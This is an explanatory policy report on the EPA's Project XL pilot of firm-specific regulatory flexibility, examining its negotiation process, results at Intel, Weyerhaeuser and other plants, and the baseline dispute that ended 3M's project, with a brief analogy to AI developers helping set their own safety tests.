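# Lessons from Firm-by-Firm Regulatory Flexibility Experiments for AI Oversight

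## What was Project XL, and how did a firm negotiate its own rules?

Project XL, short for "excellence and leadership", was a pilot programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes and enforces most national pollution rules. President Bill Clinton announced it in March 1995. A company could ask to depart from particular rules at a particular plant, and the EPA could agree if the company committed to a better environmental result than the rules would have produced. The EPA aimed for 50 projects and hoped to learn from them how to improve the rules for everyone else.

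### The ordinary system and the complaint against it

The US Congress passed separate pollution statutes for air, water, hazardous waste, pesticides and other matters, and the EPA, founded in 1970, organized its offices the same way. The General Accounting Office (GAO) examines federal agencies for Congress, and its report *Environmental Protection* (1997) described a dozen or so laws that nobody had coordinated. Under these laws, the EPA writes general standards, often a limit on what a type of plant may emit, based on what a known control technology can achieve. A permit then applies the standards to an individual plant, and state environmental agencies do much of this work for the EPA. A factory with a chimney, a drain and a waste yard may answer to several offices under several laws, and it may need a new air permit before it changes a production line.

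Critics call this style of rule "command-and-control". It had real successes, and GAO credited the period since 1970 with cleaner air and water and less lead in petrol and paint. Critics objected that it was expensive and rigid. Spending on pollution control rose from about $64 billion in 1973 to more than $121 billion in 1994, both in 1995 dollars, though those totals don't show how much a looser system would have saved. GAO's stronger, structural criticism is that an office responsible only for air has little reason to care where a pollutant goes next. Cleaning the gas from a smokestack, for example, can leave toxic sludge that somebody has to bury. The separate laws also made it hard for the EPA to reward a plant for preventing pollution at the source.

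### The bargain

Economists gave the name "tailored regulation" to rules negotiated for one firm or site in place of the general ones. *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*, an EPA-funded study by Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues, listed five defining characteristics: the regulation applies to a single facility, firms enter it voluntarily, it sets a level of performance, outside parties join the negotiation, and the regulator tries to spread what works to firms that never negotiated. Blackman and Boyd (2000), in *Tailored Regulation*, described it more narrowly, as replacing rules that dictate how a plant must control pollution with a performance standard for that plant.

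The company received regulatory flexibility, which is permission for a named firm to depart from a rule or meet it in another way. Companies often asked for a "cap", a single ceiling on a plant's total emissions, under which they could raise output on one line and lower it on another without asking first. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland and the programme's sharpest early critic, identified three attractions for industry in *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL* (1996): cheaper compliance, quick review of its plans, and not having to revisit its pollution controls whenever the market changed. She still thought the basic idea was sound if strong minimum standards backed it.

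EPA officials wanted each Project XL project to make a plant cleaner, but they also saw it as an experiment whose results should change the national system. They limited the number of experiments for that reason. Other reformers of the time proposed an "alternative path", a permanent second track on which well-behaved firms would operate under customised rules, but EPA officials rejected that reading of Project XL.

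### The politics of 1995

In November 1994 the Republican Party won control of Congress, and many of its new members wanted to cut federal regulation sharply. Vice President Al Gore was already leading a campaign to make government smaller and simpler, called "reinventing government", and the Clinton administration now extended it to environmental rules. In *Remarks on Regulatory Reform in Arlington, Virginia*, Clinton (1995) announced 25 environmental reforms at a print shop whose owner used soy ink and, by the president's account, was afraid to ask the government for advice in case it punished him. Clinton said of the companies in Project XL that if they could work out how to meet the pollution goal, "you can throw out the EPA rulebook". He contrasted the plan with both the old uniform bureaucracy and what he called "one-size-fits-all deregulation".

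That second contrast grew sharper over the year. When Clinton delivered his *Remarks to Participants in Project XL* on 3 November (Clinton, 1995), the White House was fighting 17 provisions that congressional Republicans had attached to the EPA's budget and that Clinton thought would cripple enforcement. He presented Project XL as the responsible way to reform. Government would set the bar, as in a high jump, and companies could clear it however they liked. He named eight first participants, of which six were companies (Anheuser-Busch, AT&T, Hadco, Intel, Merck and 3M) and two were regulators (the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency and California's South Coast Air Quality Management District).

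The rushed launch caused confusion and distrust. Lund, the EPA official who managed the programme, conceded in *Project XL*, a history of it, that the White House launched it with much fanfare, few details and almost no consultation. Some companies took the talk of the rulebook literally and thought the EPA could set aside acts of Congress. EPA staff and environmental groups, watching what Congress was doing, suspected that "flexibility" meant a retreat from regulation. Steinzor, the programme's leading critic, likewise thought the agency had begun building a major alternative to existing regulation without a plan. This account of the launch is probably right, since Lund and Steinzor agree on it despite their opposing positions.

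### The eight criteria

The EPA published its terms on 23 May 1995. In EPA's *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects* (1995), the agency undertook to judge each proposal on eight points:

1. Environmental results: better performance than the plant would achieve by complying with current and reasonably anticipated future rules. The EPA called this superior environmental performance.
2. Cost savings, economic opportunity or less paperwork.
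3. Support from stakeholders, the people and organisations with an interest in the plant's effect on the environment.
4. Innovation, preferably a method that prevents pollution and that cuts across air, water and waste.
5. Transferability to other plants, other industries or the EPA's own programmes.
6. Feasibility, both technical and financial.
7. Monitoring, reporting and evaluation, with objectives that the public could check.
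8. No shifting of risk onto workers or onto communities that already bear too much of it.

The list of criteria leaves out regulatory flexibility, which was what companies wanted. Wiessner (2002), in *Regulatory Innovation*, found the omission odd; she had been a lawyer for a Minnesota environmental group that took part in three projects. EPA gave the criteria no weights or thresholds and made the final choice itself, and companies it turned down could not appeal. It deliberately kept the terms loose to encourage invention. Steinzor called the result a "regulatory free-for-all" and pointed to a draft agreement in which the paper company Weyerhaeuser asked for ten pages of exemptions for one mill in Georgia. She acknowledged that the agreement was a draft, and regional EPA staff were already questioning many of the requests.

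EPA's *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects* (1997) revised the agency's guidance to define superior performance, flexibility and stakeholder involvement more closely and put those three above the other criteria. A second revision, EPA's *Notice of Process Improvements Under Project XL* (1999), divided the procedure into timed phases and introduced manuals for companies, stakeholders and EPA staff.

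### One proposal from start to finish

A hypothetical company paints steel cabinets at a single plant. Its customers keep asking for new finishes, and each change to the paint line may require a new air permit. The company would like one yearly limit on solvent vapour for the whole plant, set below what it emits now, and the freedom to rearrange its lines as long as it stays under that limit. It also offers to produce less hazardous paint sludge. Under the procedure in place in 1999, the negotiation would go roughly as follows.

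The company starts with informal talks with the EPA and the state environmental agency, for which the EPA allowed 20 to 30 days. It then spends 50 to 75 days writing a full proposal with help from both agencies. The proposal names the rules the company wants relief from and explains how the company will involve outsiders. It also includes the company's own estimates of its baseline, which is the level of performance against which improvement will be measured, and of the result it expects under the new arrangement. A plant with an open enforcement case generally has to settle it first.

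A team from EPA headquarters, the regional office and the state reviews the papers over another 40 to 60 days, sends back questions and posts the proposal on the web. A senior official, the Associate Administrator for Reinvention, decides whether the proposal should go forward. Approval at this stage gives the company only the right to negotiate.

Next the company assembles a stakeholder group of residents, employees, environmental organisations and others who help to work out the terms. It advertises in the local media and makes a special effort to reach poorer neighbours and workers below management. The EPA called the members "direct participants", as distinct from "commentors", who follow the project and send in views, and the general public, who should be able to read the documents. The agency does not choose the members, though it may tell the company that the group looks unbalanced.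 Before negotiating the terms, the group and the company agree ground rules on whether members advise or decide, whether they need consensus or a majority, and whether they will sign the final document. The EPA would spend up to $25,000 a project on independent experts to help the group understand the technical issues.

Steinzor objected to letting the company recruit its own critics. Hadco stated in its proposal that it had sought no active support from stakeholders and expected communities along its old waste route to welcome the change. Her evidence dates from 1996, and later guidance addressed several of her objections, including the need for money to hire experts, but the company still ran the process. Wiessner, who had experience inside three stakeholder groups, was less worried about who understood the chemistry. She thought a group was useful when it held the company to its promises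 and the regulators to a timetable.

Negotiation takes a further 90 to 180 days. The parties sort the company's promises by how binding each one is. The solvent ceiling becomes an enforceable commitment, which a court can compel the company to meet. The sludge reduction might be a voluntary commitment, where failure can end the project but brings no fine. A goal of eliminating solvents would be an aspiration, and nobody can hold the company accountable for missing it. The parties must also agree that the package is better than what would have happened anyway. 3M's negotiations later broke down over this question.

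They record the outcome in a final project agreement, which states what the company, the EPA and the state intend to do. The EPA opens a draft to public comment for 30 days and responds to significant objections. The agreement is not legally binding, so the regulators write its enforceable parts into a permit or a rule. A new or amended permit is enough if the existing rules allow the project. Otherwise, the EPA issues a site-specific rule, which replaces the general rule at that plant only, and the state may have to adopt a matching rule.

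Once the project is running, the company reports its emissions in a form the neighbours can understand, and the regulators compare them with the agreed terms. The government or a private citizen can sue the company if it exceeds the solvent limit. If it neglects the sludge, the EPA can cancel the agreement and return the plant to the ordinary rules.

The EPA, the state agency and the company could each veto the deal. The stakeholder group could veto the company's plans only if the ground rules gave it that power. If it did so, the EPA would normally conclude that the project lacked community support and reject it. Otherwise, the group's opinion was influential but not binding. Even Steinzor accepted that a strict rule of consensus would probably have ended industry's interest. She proposed that dissenters file minority reports for the regulators to consider.

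### What the EPA could waive, and what it could not

Congress passed no statute for Project XL, so the EPA ran it under existing laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. When negotiating with a firm, the agency could change requirements in its own regulations but not those Congress had written into law. For example, several provisions of the Clean Air Act restrict a company's freedom to offset emissions from a regulated source with cuts at an unregulated one, and the EPA might have had no power to grant a cabinet maker such a trade.

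At first the EPA planned to use enforcement discretion, leaving the general rule in place and promising not to prosecute. EPA staff had a motto for this position, which Steinzor printed at the head of her article: "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL." But American environmental statutes also let private citizens sue polluters, and a promise from the EPA does not bind a neighbour or a competitor. Companies saw this danger at once, so the EPA moved to permits and site-specific rules, which change what counts as compliance. According to Lund, opponents could still challenge the EPA, but the company was safe. Steinzor doubted that the company was that safe, because a court might strike down a rule that rested on a hastily assembled record.

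Industry wanted Congress to settle the matter by passing a law. Members introduced bills in 1997 and 1999, but by early 2000 Congress had not seriously considered any of them. The EPA did not push for legislation in the early years, partly because it distrusted what the Congress of 1995 and 1996 might write, and partly because it thought a fixed statutory minimum would reassure the public. In its 1997 guidance, the EPA maintained that statutory limits had generally not been a real barrier to projects that met its criteria. It had approved only three projects by then, which was little evidence about the ideas companies had abandoned or never submitted. A few months later, GAO concluded that the agency could make useful changes under existing laws but would struggle to make major ones.

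Clinton based the programme on the premise that companies often know their business "a whole lot better than the Government does". The premise applies at least as well to artificial intelligence, where the company that trains a model usually knows more than any regulator about how the model behaves and which parts of that behaviour can be measured. In Project XL, the firm not only knew more than the regulator but also drew up the first estimate of the baseline. A regulator who asks an AI developer to help define its own safety tests depends on the firm in the same way.

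## What did the approved projects achieve?

By December 2001 the EPA had signed 51 final project agreements, one more than its goal, though most of the projects were too new to have results. Two early ones, at an Intel chip factory and a Weyerhaeuser pulp mill, had several years of data. Both plants stayed within their new air limits, and both companies benefited from the agreements. It is harder to say how much cleaner the plants became, because the companies supplied the figures and the EPA often compared them with what an ordinary permit would have allowed, which was far more than either plant emitted.

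### How many projects were there?

Published totals disagree because the EPA counted different things at different times. It had hoped to reach its target within two years of May 1995 and to approve each project within six months. In August 1996, when the agency had accepted 13 company proposals for negotiation, Steinzor could find only one final agreement to read. In August 1998, the EPA had 9 projects under way and 20 in development. In early 2000, Lund counted 50 experiments, including those still in development. That November, the EPA listed 16 projects that had run for a year or more and 37 that were newer or unfinished. By January 2001, according to EPA's *Project XL Progress Report* (2001) on Intel, 50 projects had reached the "implementation phase".

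A project entered that phase when the parties signed, even if the company could not yet use its new freedom. The drug maker Ortho-McNeil, for example, signed in September 2000 so that it could treat small batches of mixed chemical and radioactive waste in its own laboratory without a hazardous-waste permit. The EPA did not propose the necessary rule until July 2001, and Pennsylvania was still waiting for the final version that August. At least three other sponsors also signed in September 2000, so the jump in the total at the end of that year is little evidence of results.

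The count of 51 comes from EPA's *Program Accomplishments*, the opening chapter of a December 2001 report. By then the electronics firm Molex had completed its project, the juice maker Jack M. Berry had closed its own, and the circuit-board maker Hadco was about to close its project too. The other 48 remained open. Only 24 of the 51 agreements were with individual companies, including two each with IBM and International Paper. Most of the rest were with cities, counties, state agencies, military bases, universities and an egg producers' cooperative.

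The EPA stopped accepting proposals in January 2003, according to a November 2004 copy of the programme's home page. The page also quotes the agency's head, Christie Whitman, calling Project XL "a model of how EPA should work with all environmental stakeholders". The agency later sorted the projects into completed, active, terminated and withdrawn on its web page *XL Projects*, but the page doesn't give a total for each group.

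### Intel in Chandler, Arizona

Intel opened a chip factory, Fab 12, in Chandler in 1996. A typical Intel plant changes its process chemicals 35 to 40 times a year and starts making a new generation of chips every 18 to 30 months. Under ordinary air permits, many of those changes might have needed a separate review. The reviews could have caused delays, which mattered because Intel competed by getting new chips to market first.

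Intel submitted its proposal in June 1995 and in November 1996 signed an agreement that capped each major pollutant for the whole 720-acre site. Under the caps, Intel could change chemicals, rearrange equipment or even build another factory there without a new air-permit review. It could also combine its routine reports to federal, state, county and city offices into four quarterly reports and one annual report.

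In return, Intel accepted emissions caps low enough to keep the entire site a "minor source", the Clean Air Act's category for smaller polluters, however many factories it built there. It also promised to recycle water and waste, publish its environmental data on the internet and keep its manufacturing buildings at least 1,000 feet from homes, which was twenty times the distance local zoning required, according to EPA's project summary, *Intel Corporation*. Regulators could enforce the air and wastewater limits, but no regulation backed the other promises.

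The plant was new, so it had no past emissions to serve as a baseline. The EPA instead estimated what a conventional minor-source permit might have allowed. The table compares that estimate with the caps and Intel's reported emissions, in tons per year.

| Pollutant | Estimated ordinary permit | Project XL cap | Reported 1997 | Reported 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile organic compounds (solvent vapours) | under 50 | 40 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
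| Nitrogen oxides | under 50 | 49 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Carbon monoxide | under 100 | 49 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 250 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fine particles | under 70 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hazardous air pollutants, combined | 25 | 20 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Intel clearly met its caps, but it is less clear how much the caps achieved. For sulphur dioxide, the cap was 98 per cent below the estimated permit limit, but the plant emitted less than half a ton a year and would have been far below either limit. For nitrogen oxides, the cap was barely lower than the ordinary limit. The caps mattered most as a limit on growth, because a second factory's emissions would count towards them too. In 2000 Intel decided to build a second factory for $2 billion, and the EPA expected it to operate under the existing caps.

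Intel also promised that its emissions would not grow faster than its production, and it devised its own metric to measure this. It defined output as the area of silicon processed divided by the width of the smallest transistor, divided each year's emissions by that output, and set the 1997 result at 1.0. By 1999 the index had fallen to 0.26 for solvent vapours and 0.84 for hazardous pollutants, which the EPA recorded as progress.

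Part of that fall would have happened without any environmental effort. The formula measures output as silicon area divided by transistor width, so the index drops when transistors shrink. Moving from the 0.35-micron transistors of 1997 to a 0.25-micron process, which the plant was preparing for late that year, would cut the index by 29 per cent even if each square inch of silicon caused the same pollution as before. The index for hazardous pollutants fell by 30 per cent in 1998, while the reported tonnage more than doubled. The solvent index fell too far for smaller transistors to explain the whole drop. Intel could reasonably answer that smaller transistors make a more useful chip, so its measure captures output better than silicon area does. But starting from 1997 also made the fall larger, because the plant had opened recently and a factory that is still filling its production lines usually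 looks inefficient. By Intel's measure, output more than tripled the following year.

The water and waste results were mixed but mostly good. Intel promised to send water equal to 55 per cent of its fresh-water intake for recycling in 1999, and it sent 61 per cent. It recycled 67 per cent of its solid waste that year, against a goal of 55, and 84 per cent in 2001. It had also promised to use only treated wastewater in its cooling towers and landscaping. It reached 80 per cent in 1997, spent $300,000 a year on removing phosphate and then told the stakeholder group that going beyond 95 per cent would cost too much. The parties lowered the goal to 95 per cent in January 1999, and Intel reached 98 per cent that year. The revision looks sensible, but a reader who sees only the later goal won't know that Intel missed the first one. None of these promises had a baseline, because no earlier rule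 or standard covered them.

The EPA compiled its account from the agreement, a conference call among the parties and Intel's own reports. It listed no independent measurements among its sources, although Maricopa County oversaw the plant's air permit and the city of Chandler oversaw its wastewater permit.

The clearest benefit to Intel was speed. The EPA estimated that the caps spared the company 30 to 50 permit reviews a year. In its December 2001 report, the agency credited the caps with preventing "millions of dollars in production delays" but gave no calculation for that sum. The number of reviews is plausible given how often a plant of this kind changes its chemicals, but it is an estimate of what would have happened under a permit Intel did not have.

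### The objections to Intel's project

Environmental groups objected to how Intel ran the negotiations and to the kind of cap it wanted. In April 1996 David Matusow, a software engineer on Intel's stakeholder panel, and a lawyer advising the panel's local members complained in writing to the EPA that Intel had left out the plant's workers, withheld important documents and provided no money for independent technical advice. Matusow had attended unpaid evening meetings twice a week for several months. That July the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a national environmental group, threatened to withdraw its support for Project XL altogether because companies did not have to reach agreement with their communities.

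Two months after his complaint, Matusow told Steinzor that some of the problems had been addressed, largely because the mediator Intel had hired stepped in. The EPA later described the residents' panel as a "full partner" in the project and pointed to 25,000 notices hand-delivered to local homes. Lund defended leaving companies in charge of these groups, arguing that if the EPA had run them, it would have had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs committees that advise federal agencies. That explains why the EPA didn't run the groups itself, but it doesn't address the complaint about withheld documents.

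Intel's record after signing was better. Residents helped redesign its reports, and the EPA liked the result enough to recommend internet reporting to all later projects. Matusow was still on the EPA's list of stakeholder contacts in January 2001. Residents and the neighbouring Gila River Indian Community took part in negotiating the agreement's renewal that year, according to EPA's *Renewal of Final Project Agreement* (2001). Whitman signed the agreement for another five years in January 2002. The renewal is good evidence that the people closest to the plant found the arrangement tolerable, although they had no laboratory of their own.

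The caps add different chemicals together, so a company that must keep its combined hazardous pollutants below 20 tons could switch from a mild chemical to a more toxic one and stay within the limit. Steinzor raised this problem about site-wide caps in general and named Intel's proposal as a prominent example. The final agreement partly addressed this by setting separate limits for phosphine and sulphuric acid, and later for arsine, a poisonous gas used in chipmaking. It also required concentrations of hazardous pollutants to stay within Arizona's health guidelines at the property line and elsewhere on the site. When Intel introduced a chemical that the guidelines covered, it had to model how the fumes would spread, and it did so for four new chemicals in late 1997. In its 1996 agreement with the EPA, Intel also made a voluntary commitment to assess the highest concentrations of certain chemicals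 that employees and visitors might breathe.

### Weyerhaeuser's Flint River mill

Weyerhaeuser's mill in Oglethorpe, Georgia, makes the absorbent pulp in nappies. In January 1997, the company agreed to work towards halving the wastewater from its bleach plant by 2006 in exchange for flexibility on air pollution. National rules for pulp mills would have required it to fit controls to particular vents. Weyerhaeuser could instead remove toxic chemicals from the water circulating in the mill, so that less would evaporate, as long as the total reduction was at least as large. Lund cited this as a good example of trading between air and water.

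By the middle of 2001, Weyerhaeuser's mill had not made the cut in water discharge that it had planned in exchange for flexibility on air rules. Its bleach plant discharged 20 cubic metres for each ton of pulp in the baseline years of 1993 to 1995, and the same amount in every year from 1996 to 2000 and in the first half of 2001. *Innovations in Core Functions*, a 1999 EPA report, had called the planned cut "equally impressive" beside the expected national effects of the agency's new rule for pulp mills. Two years later the EPA acknowledged that the goal was "not currently feasible", though Weyerhaeuser was still testing technology and had five years left. The agency nevertheless issued the site-specific air rule in June 2001. It maintained that the mill would release fewer hazardous pollutants under this rule than under the national one. The air flexibility may therefore have been worthwhile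 by itself, but it was no longer clear what the mill's neighbours downstream had gained in return.

As at Intel, the mill's permitted air emissions were higher than its actual emissions. Weyerhaeuser accepted caps 60 per cent below what a standard permit would allow. For particles, this reduced the limit from 1,472 tons a year to 589. But the mill had emitted only 457 tons in 1995, before the agreement, and it emitted about 440 in 2000. The EPA reported that emissions fell by much less than 60 per cent over the course of the project, with reductions ranging from about 8 per cent for nitrogen oxides to 18 per cent for the sulphur compounds that make pulp mills smell.

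The choice of period affects the results for the river too. In its December 2001 summary, the EPA reported that biological oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste takes out of the water, had fallen by 27 per cent, which is close to the average reduction since 1996. But the level was 19 per cent below the baseline in 2000 and only 8 per cent below it in the first half of 2001, when solid particles in the wastewater also rose above their baseline. The EPA explained that the mill empties its holding pond in the first months of each year, which temporarily raises both figures, and that the mill never exceeded its permit. Emptying the pond accounts for some of the rise in early 2001, but the full-year results had also been getting worse since 1998. The mill had promised to save a million gallons of water a day, but it took 11.11 million gallons a day from the river in 2000, compared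 with 11.18 million in the baseline years.

Solid waste at Weyerhaeuser's mill fell from 690 pounds per ton of pulp in 1995 to 489 in 2000, then rose to 564 because of an unreliable kiln. Reusing lime mud, a waste product, saved the company $200,000 a year, and it expected to avoid $10 million of future spending on environmental equipment. Weyerhaeuser supplied these figures. The Quality Management Institute, an outside body, audited the environmental management system of the company's forestry division, but such audits examine procedures and don't test discharges.

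The ten-page list of exemptions that troubled Steinzor had included a ban on future state and local fees for the mill's waste, permission to put wet waste in its landfill, and an end to its spill prevention plan. When the EPA later described the flexibility it had granted, it mentioned neither the ban on fees nor the end of the spill plan, so its staff probably struck them out. It did list the landfill exemption, for non-hazardous waste. The mill could also stop sampling fish, since its effluent no longer contained detectable dioxin, and certify compliance once a year instead of sending periodic discharge reports.

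### Merck's Stonewall plant

The drug company Merck proposed a different kind of trade for its Stonewall plant in Elkton, Virginia. It would convert the plant's power station from coal to cleaner-burning natural gas. For each pound this cut from emissions of sulphur dioxide and other gases, Merck would be allowed to emit another pound of solvent vapour elsewhere on the site, under a cap based on the plant's actual past emissions.

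That was a stricter starting point than an estimate of what a permit might allow, and anyone can check whether a plant has stopped burning coal. The weakness was in setting a rate for trading sulphur dioxide against solvents, since they do different kinds of harm and some of the solvents might be toxic. NRDC asked in May 1996 why Merck had chosen 1992 and 1993 as its baseline years, how it had estimated its emissions, which operations would emit more, and what limits the new arrangement would replace. Steinzor thought the proposal was relatively well developed but was troubled that it left out such basic facts. She also doubted that residents without NRDC's expertise would have known to ask for them.

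Merck and the EPA signed an agreement, and in 2001 the EPA combined data from Merck and 18 other sponsors into national results.

### The combined results

According to the EPA, those 19 projects eliminated 28,319 tons of common air pollutants between 1997 and 2001. They also reduced solvent vapours by 2,467 tons and recycled 20,540 tons of solid waste. The sponsors reported the data, and the totals include projections for 2001.

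The table gives no baseline, and the choice of baseline could explain a total that large. The Flint River mill emitted about 10,000 tons a year less of the four pollutants in the EPA's category than a standard permit would have allowed. Compared with the mill's own earlier emissions, the reduction would be a small fraction of that. Another of the EPA's examples has the same problem. In 2000, the data-storage company Imation emitted 22 tons of solvent vapour at its plant in Camarillo, California, under a cap of 150, and the EPA called this an 85 per cent reduction below what was allowable.

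The report also contains errors that a careful outside reader would probably have caught. According to the table, the projects reused 1,237 million gallons of water a day, about as much as New York City uses. Intel, whose water programme was one of the larger ones, reused 205 million gallons in all of 1999. The EPA most likely attached a daily unit to a cumulative total. In the text on Weyerhaeuser, five of the six air pollutants have exactly the same tonnage for 1999 as for 1998. These errors suggest that nobody audited the numbers before the agency used them as evidence of success, though they don't show that the projects failed.

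Savings are easier to believe, since companies have their own reasons to track costs. The chemical manufacturer Crompton reported saving about $3.6 million at its West Virginia plant between 1997 and the middle of 2001. Most of this came from wasting less material, though, and the company separately valued its relief from a hazardous-waste requirement at $800,000 over five years. At International Paper's mill in Maine, engineers working on a cleaner discharge noticed that they could heat part of the process with warm wastewater. A $15,000 investment cut the mill's energy bill by $500,000 a year. The mill might have found that saving under the ordinary rules, but the project gave its engineers a reason to look. The mill also reduced its discharge of oxygen-consuming chemicals by about 36 per cent.

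Other savings were forecasts or rested on generous assumptions. NASA expected to save $186,500 a year on paperwork at a test site in New Mexico. Ortho-McNeil calculated that it had saved $105,000 in 2000 by treating nine samples of waste itself. It assumed that it would otherwise have paid a minimum charge of $35,000 for each of three shipments. The EPA's figures also exclude what the companies spent negotiating their agreements.

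Intel had wanted faster permitting most, and Imation and Weyerhaeuser benefited from caps similar to Intel's. Faster permitting may be worth more than any saving on pollution control to a company that often changes its products, but the EPA could estimate its value only by guessing how many reviews the old system would have required and how long they would have taken.

### Which of Steinzor's criticisms held up?

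Regulators seem to have removed the worst of the exemptions that Steinzor criticised at Flint River. She also feared that the EPA's overstretched staff would lose control of the experiments and allow serious environmental damage. The results from Intel and Weyerhaeuser don't support that fear. Both plants stayed within their caps, and Intel's neighbours could follow its emissions more easily than before.

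Her doubts about trading one kind of pollution for another look stronger after the Weyerhaeuser results, because the company obtained its air rule while its bleach plant was discharging as much water as ever. She had recommended that companies show reductions in actual emissions, and the comparisons with permit limits at both plants show why that mattered. Lund's verdict in 2000 that many of the results were encouraging is fair for waste, energy and public reporting, but too generous for air pollution, where the largest percentage cuts were in what the companies were allowed to emit.

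Steinzor also warned that an exemption for one firm would be unfair to its competitors. The EPA's praise for the Intel project supports her, since the agency called the faster permits "a real competitive advantage" in an industry where companies race to bring out new chips. She pointed out that the unfairness would disappear if the EPA offered the same terms to the whole industry.

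## Why could 3M and the EPA not agree on what counted as better performance?

3M's tape factory in Hutchinson, Minnesota, emitted far less than the law allowed, largely because the company had installed pollution controls that no rule required. For Project XL, 3M offered to accept a limit far below its legal one but about twice its actual emissions. 3M and Minnesota's regulators considered this an improvement, but the EPA and national environmental groups disagreed. 3M, which President Clinton had named as a participant in November 1995, withdrew without an agreement in December 1996.

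### The plant and the offer

Hutchinson was 3M's largest factory in the United States. One building made magnetic tape for video and sound recording, and the other made adhesive tape. Both used organic solvents to spread coatings on film, and the solvents evaporated as the coatings dried. Solvent vapour helps form smog, and some of the solvents, such as toluene, were on the Clean Air Act's list of hazardous air pollutants. Twelve of the 13 coating lines had pollution controls, but regulations required them on only four. According to Wiessner, solvent emissions fell from 18,453 tons in 1989 to 2,307 tons in 1995, while production rose by 67 per cent.

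3M had its own definition of "better" before Project XL existed. In 1993 Minnesota had given the company's tape plant in St Paul a single site-wide cap, and 3M then drafted a bill for Congress that would have offered similar permits elsewhere. Under the bill, a plant's cap for its main type of pollution would normally be 25 per cent below what the law allowed it to emit. The company adapted this plan for its Project XL proposal.

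The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency, the state's environmental regulator, drafted the terms in its *Outline for Revised Final Project Agreement* (1996). As long as 3M complied with its new permit, it could build and alter production lines without amending the permit. For ten years, the site could emit up to 4,500 tons of solvent vapour a year, including no more than 3,000 tons of hazardous air pollutants. In return, 3M would put controls on large new sources, keep toxic emissions below state health limits, publish its emissions on the internet and track them against production.

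By June 1996 the project had become the first in the country to reach public notice, according to Thorvig's *Overview of 3M Hutchinson MinnesotaXL Permit*. State officials believed that the EPA accepted the caps until the agency's comments, sent at the end of the consultation, showed otherwise.

### Five ways to set the baseline

The parties could have measured improvement from at least five starting points:

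- Permitted emissions are what the law allows the plant to release.
- Emissions before voluntary controls are what it would release if it switched off all the equipment that no rule requires.
- Actual emissions are what it released in a recent year.
- Expected emissions after expansion are a forecast for a larger plant.
- Emissions per unit of output are the tonnage divided by production.

A hypothetical plant shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It has a permit for 1,000 tons a year and emits 400, but would emit 700 without its voluntary controls. It makes 100 units of product and plans to make 200, which would raise its emissions to 800 tons with the same controls. It proposes a cap of 600 tons. The table compares that cap, and 3M's cap on solvent vapour, with each baseline.

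| Baseline | Invented plant | Cap of 600 tons | Hutchinson | Cap of 4,500 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 1,000 tons | 40% lower | about 33,000 tons | 86% lower |
| Before voluntary controls | 700 tons | 14% lower | 17,181 tons | 74% lower |
| Expected after expansion | 800 tons | 25% lower | 3,280 to 6,687 tons | from 37% higher to 33% lower |
| Actual | 400 tons | 50% higher | 2,307 tons | 95% higher |
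| Per unit of output | 4 tons | 25% lower if output doubles, 50% higher if it stays the same | – | – |

Each baseline can mislead. Steinzor pointed out that permits may be old and lenient, so a cut in permitted emissions may do little to reduce actual emissions, as at Weyerhaeuser's mill. A baseline of actual emissions, though it looks the fairest, gives an old, dirty plant credit for cuts that stricter rules would soon require anyway. A baseline that includes forecast expansion lets the company pollute more even if it never expands. Steinzor suggested making any allowance for new construction only once it was built. Measuring emissions per unit of output avoids that problem, but, as at Intel, the rate can fall while total tonnage rises.

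EPA staff proposed a more demanding comparison in the agency's *Meeting Package* for 16 July 1996. They defined superior performance at Hutchinson as lower emissions across the site than would have occurred under the ordinary rules, without Project XL. They called this an "actuals to actuals test". The test allowed emissions to rise above their 1995 level, because a growing plant would have emitted more under the ordinary rules too. Suppose the ordinary rules would have forced the invented plant to fit strict controls to its new lines, so that it emitted 500 tons after doubling its output. If it emitted 600 tons under its special agreement, it would fail the test.

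This was the right question to ask of an experiment, but nobody could observe the answer, and 3M and the EPA disagreed about nearly every assumption needed to estimate it.

### Credit for past cuts

3M wanted recognition for controls it had installed voluntarily. It could legally have switched many of them off, and it thought a company that had acted early should not face a tougher baseline than one that had waited. The complaint is reasonable, because if 3M had left its lines uncontrolled until 1995, it could have offered the same equipment as its side of the bargain.

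The EPA refused to let 3M use past pollution cuts to offset new pollution. Its staff proposed assuming that, without Project XL, 3M would have kept its voluntary controls running. This was plausible because the company had installed them under its own policy, partly to avoid waste and partly to show the public that its pollution was falling.

NRDC had fought over the same issue in the 1980s. The EPA had proposed to let a Sohio fuel terminal in Ohio use credits from earlier pollution controls, and claimed that emissions would fall overall. NRDC showed that actual emissions would rise. The EPA accepted a similar objection to a deal for a BFGoodrich chemical plant in Ohio, changed the baseline to actual emissions and rejected the deal. With that history, NRDC was unlikely to welcome a cap at nearly double a plant's emissions. In its comments on Hutchinson, NRDC (1996) calculated that the cap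 would let the factory emit more solvent vapour than all but 70 facilities in the country.

### Products nobody could predict

In 1996, 3M spun off its data-storage business as Imation. The magnetic-tape building at Hutchinson would gradually switch to adhesive products, but 3M could not say exactly which ones. The magnetic-tape lines recovered about 99 per cent of their solvent, while 3M assumed only 90 per cent control on adhesive lines. Replacing a tape line with an adhesive line could therefore add several hundred tons of emissions a year.

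3M forecast emissions of 5,339 tons in 2006 if the plant ran near full capacity. The state agency assumed better controls and estimated about 3,280 tons, well below the proposed cap. NRDC objected that even this estimate included 1,810 tons for the magnetic-tape building, whose old lines 3M was about to close. Without that building, the estimate was 1,468 tons for the existing adhesive lines, and NRDC wanted 3M to justify any allowance for new equipment separately.

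Supporters of the project responded to the uncertainty by noting that the state would review the caps in 1998, 2001 and 2005 and could lower them but never raise them. They also argued that a very tight cap would push 3M towards burning off its solvent vapour, a safe way to comply, and away from experimenting with low-solvent coatings that might work less well at first. NRDC replied that the draft did not oblige the state to tighten the permit if a review found 3M emitting more than the ordinary rules would have allowed.

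### A promise that a court could enforce

On 30 July, thirty people from the company, both agencies and the state's advisory committee met for a day. They settled several practical points, including how long 3M could store hazardous waste. Ronchak (1996), in *Meeting Summary*, recorded that participants generally agreed the permit should require superior environmental performance but "were not able to agree" on what it was.

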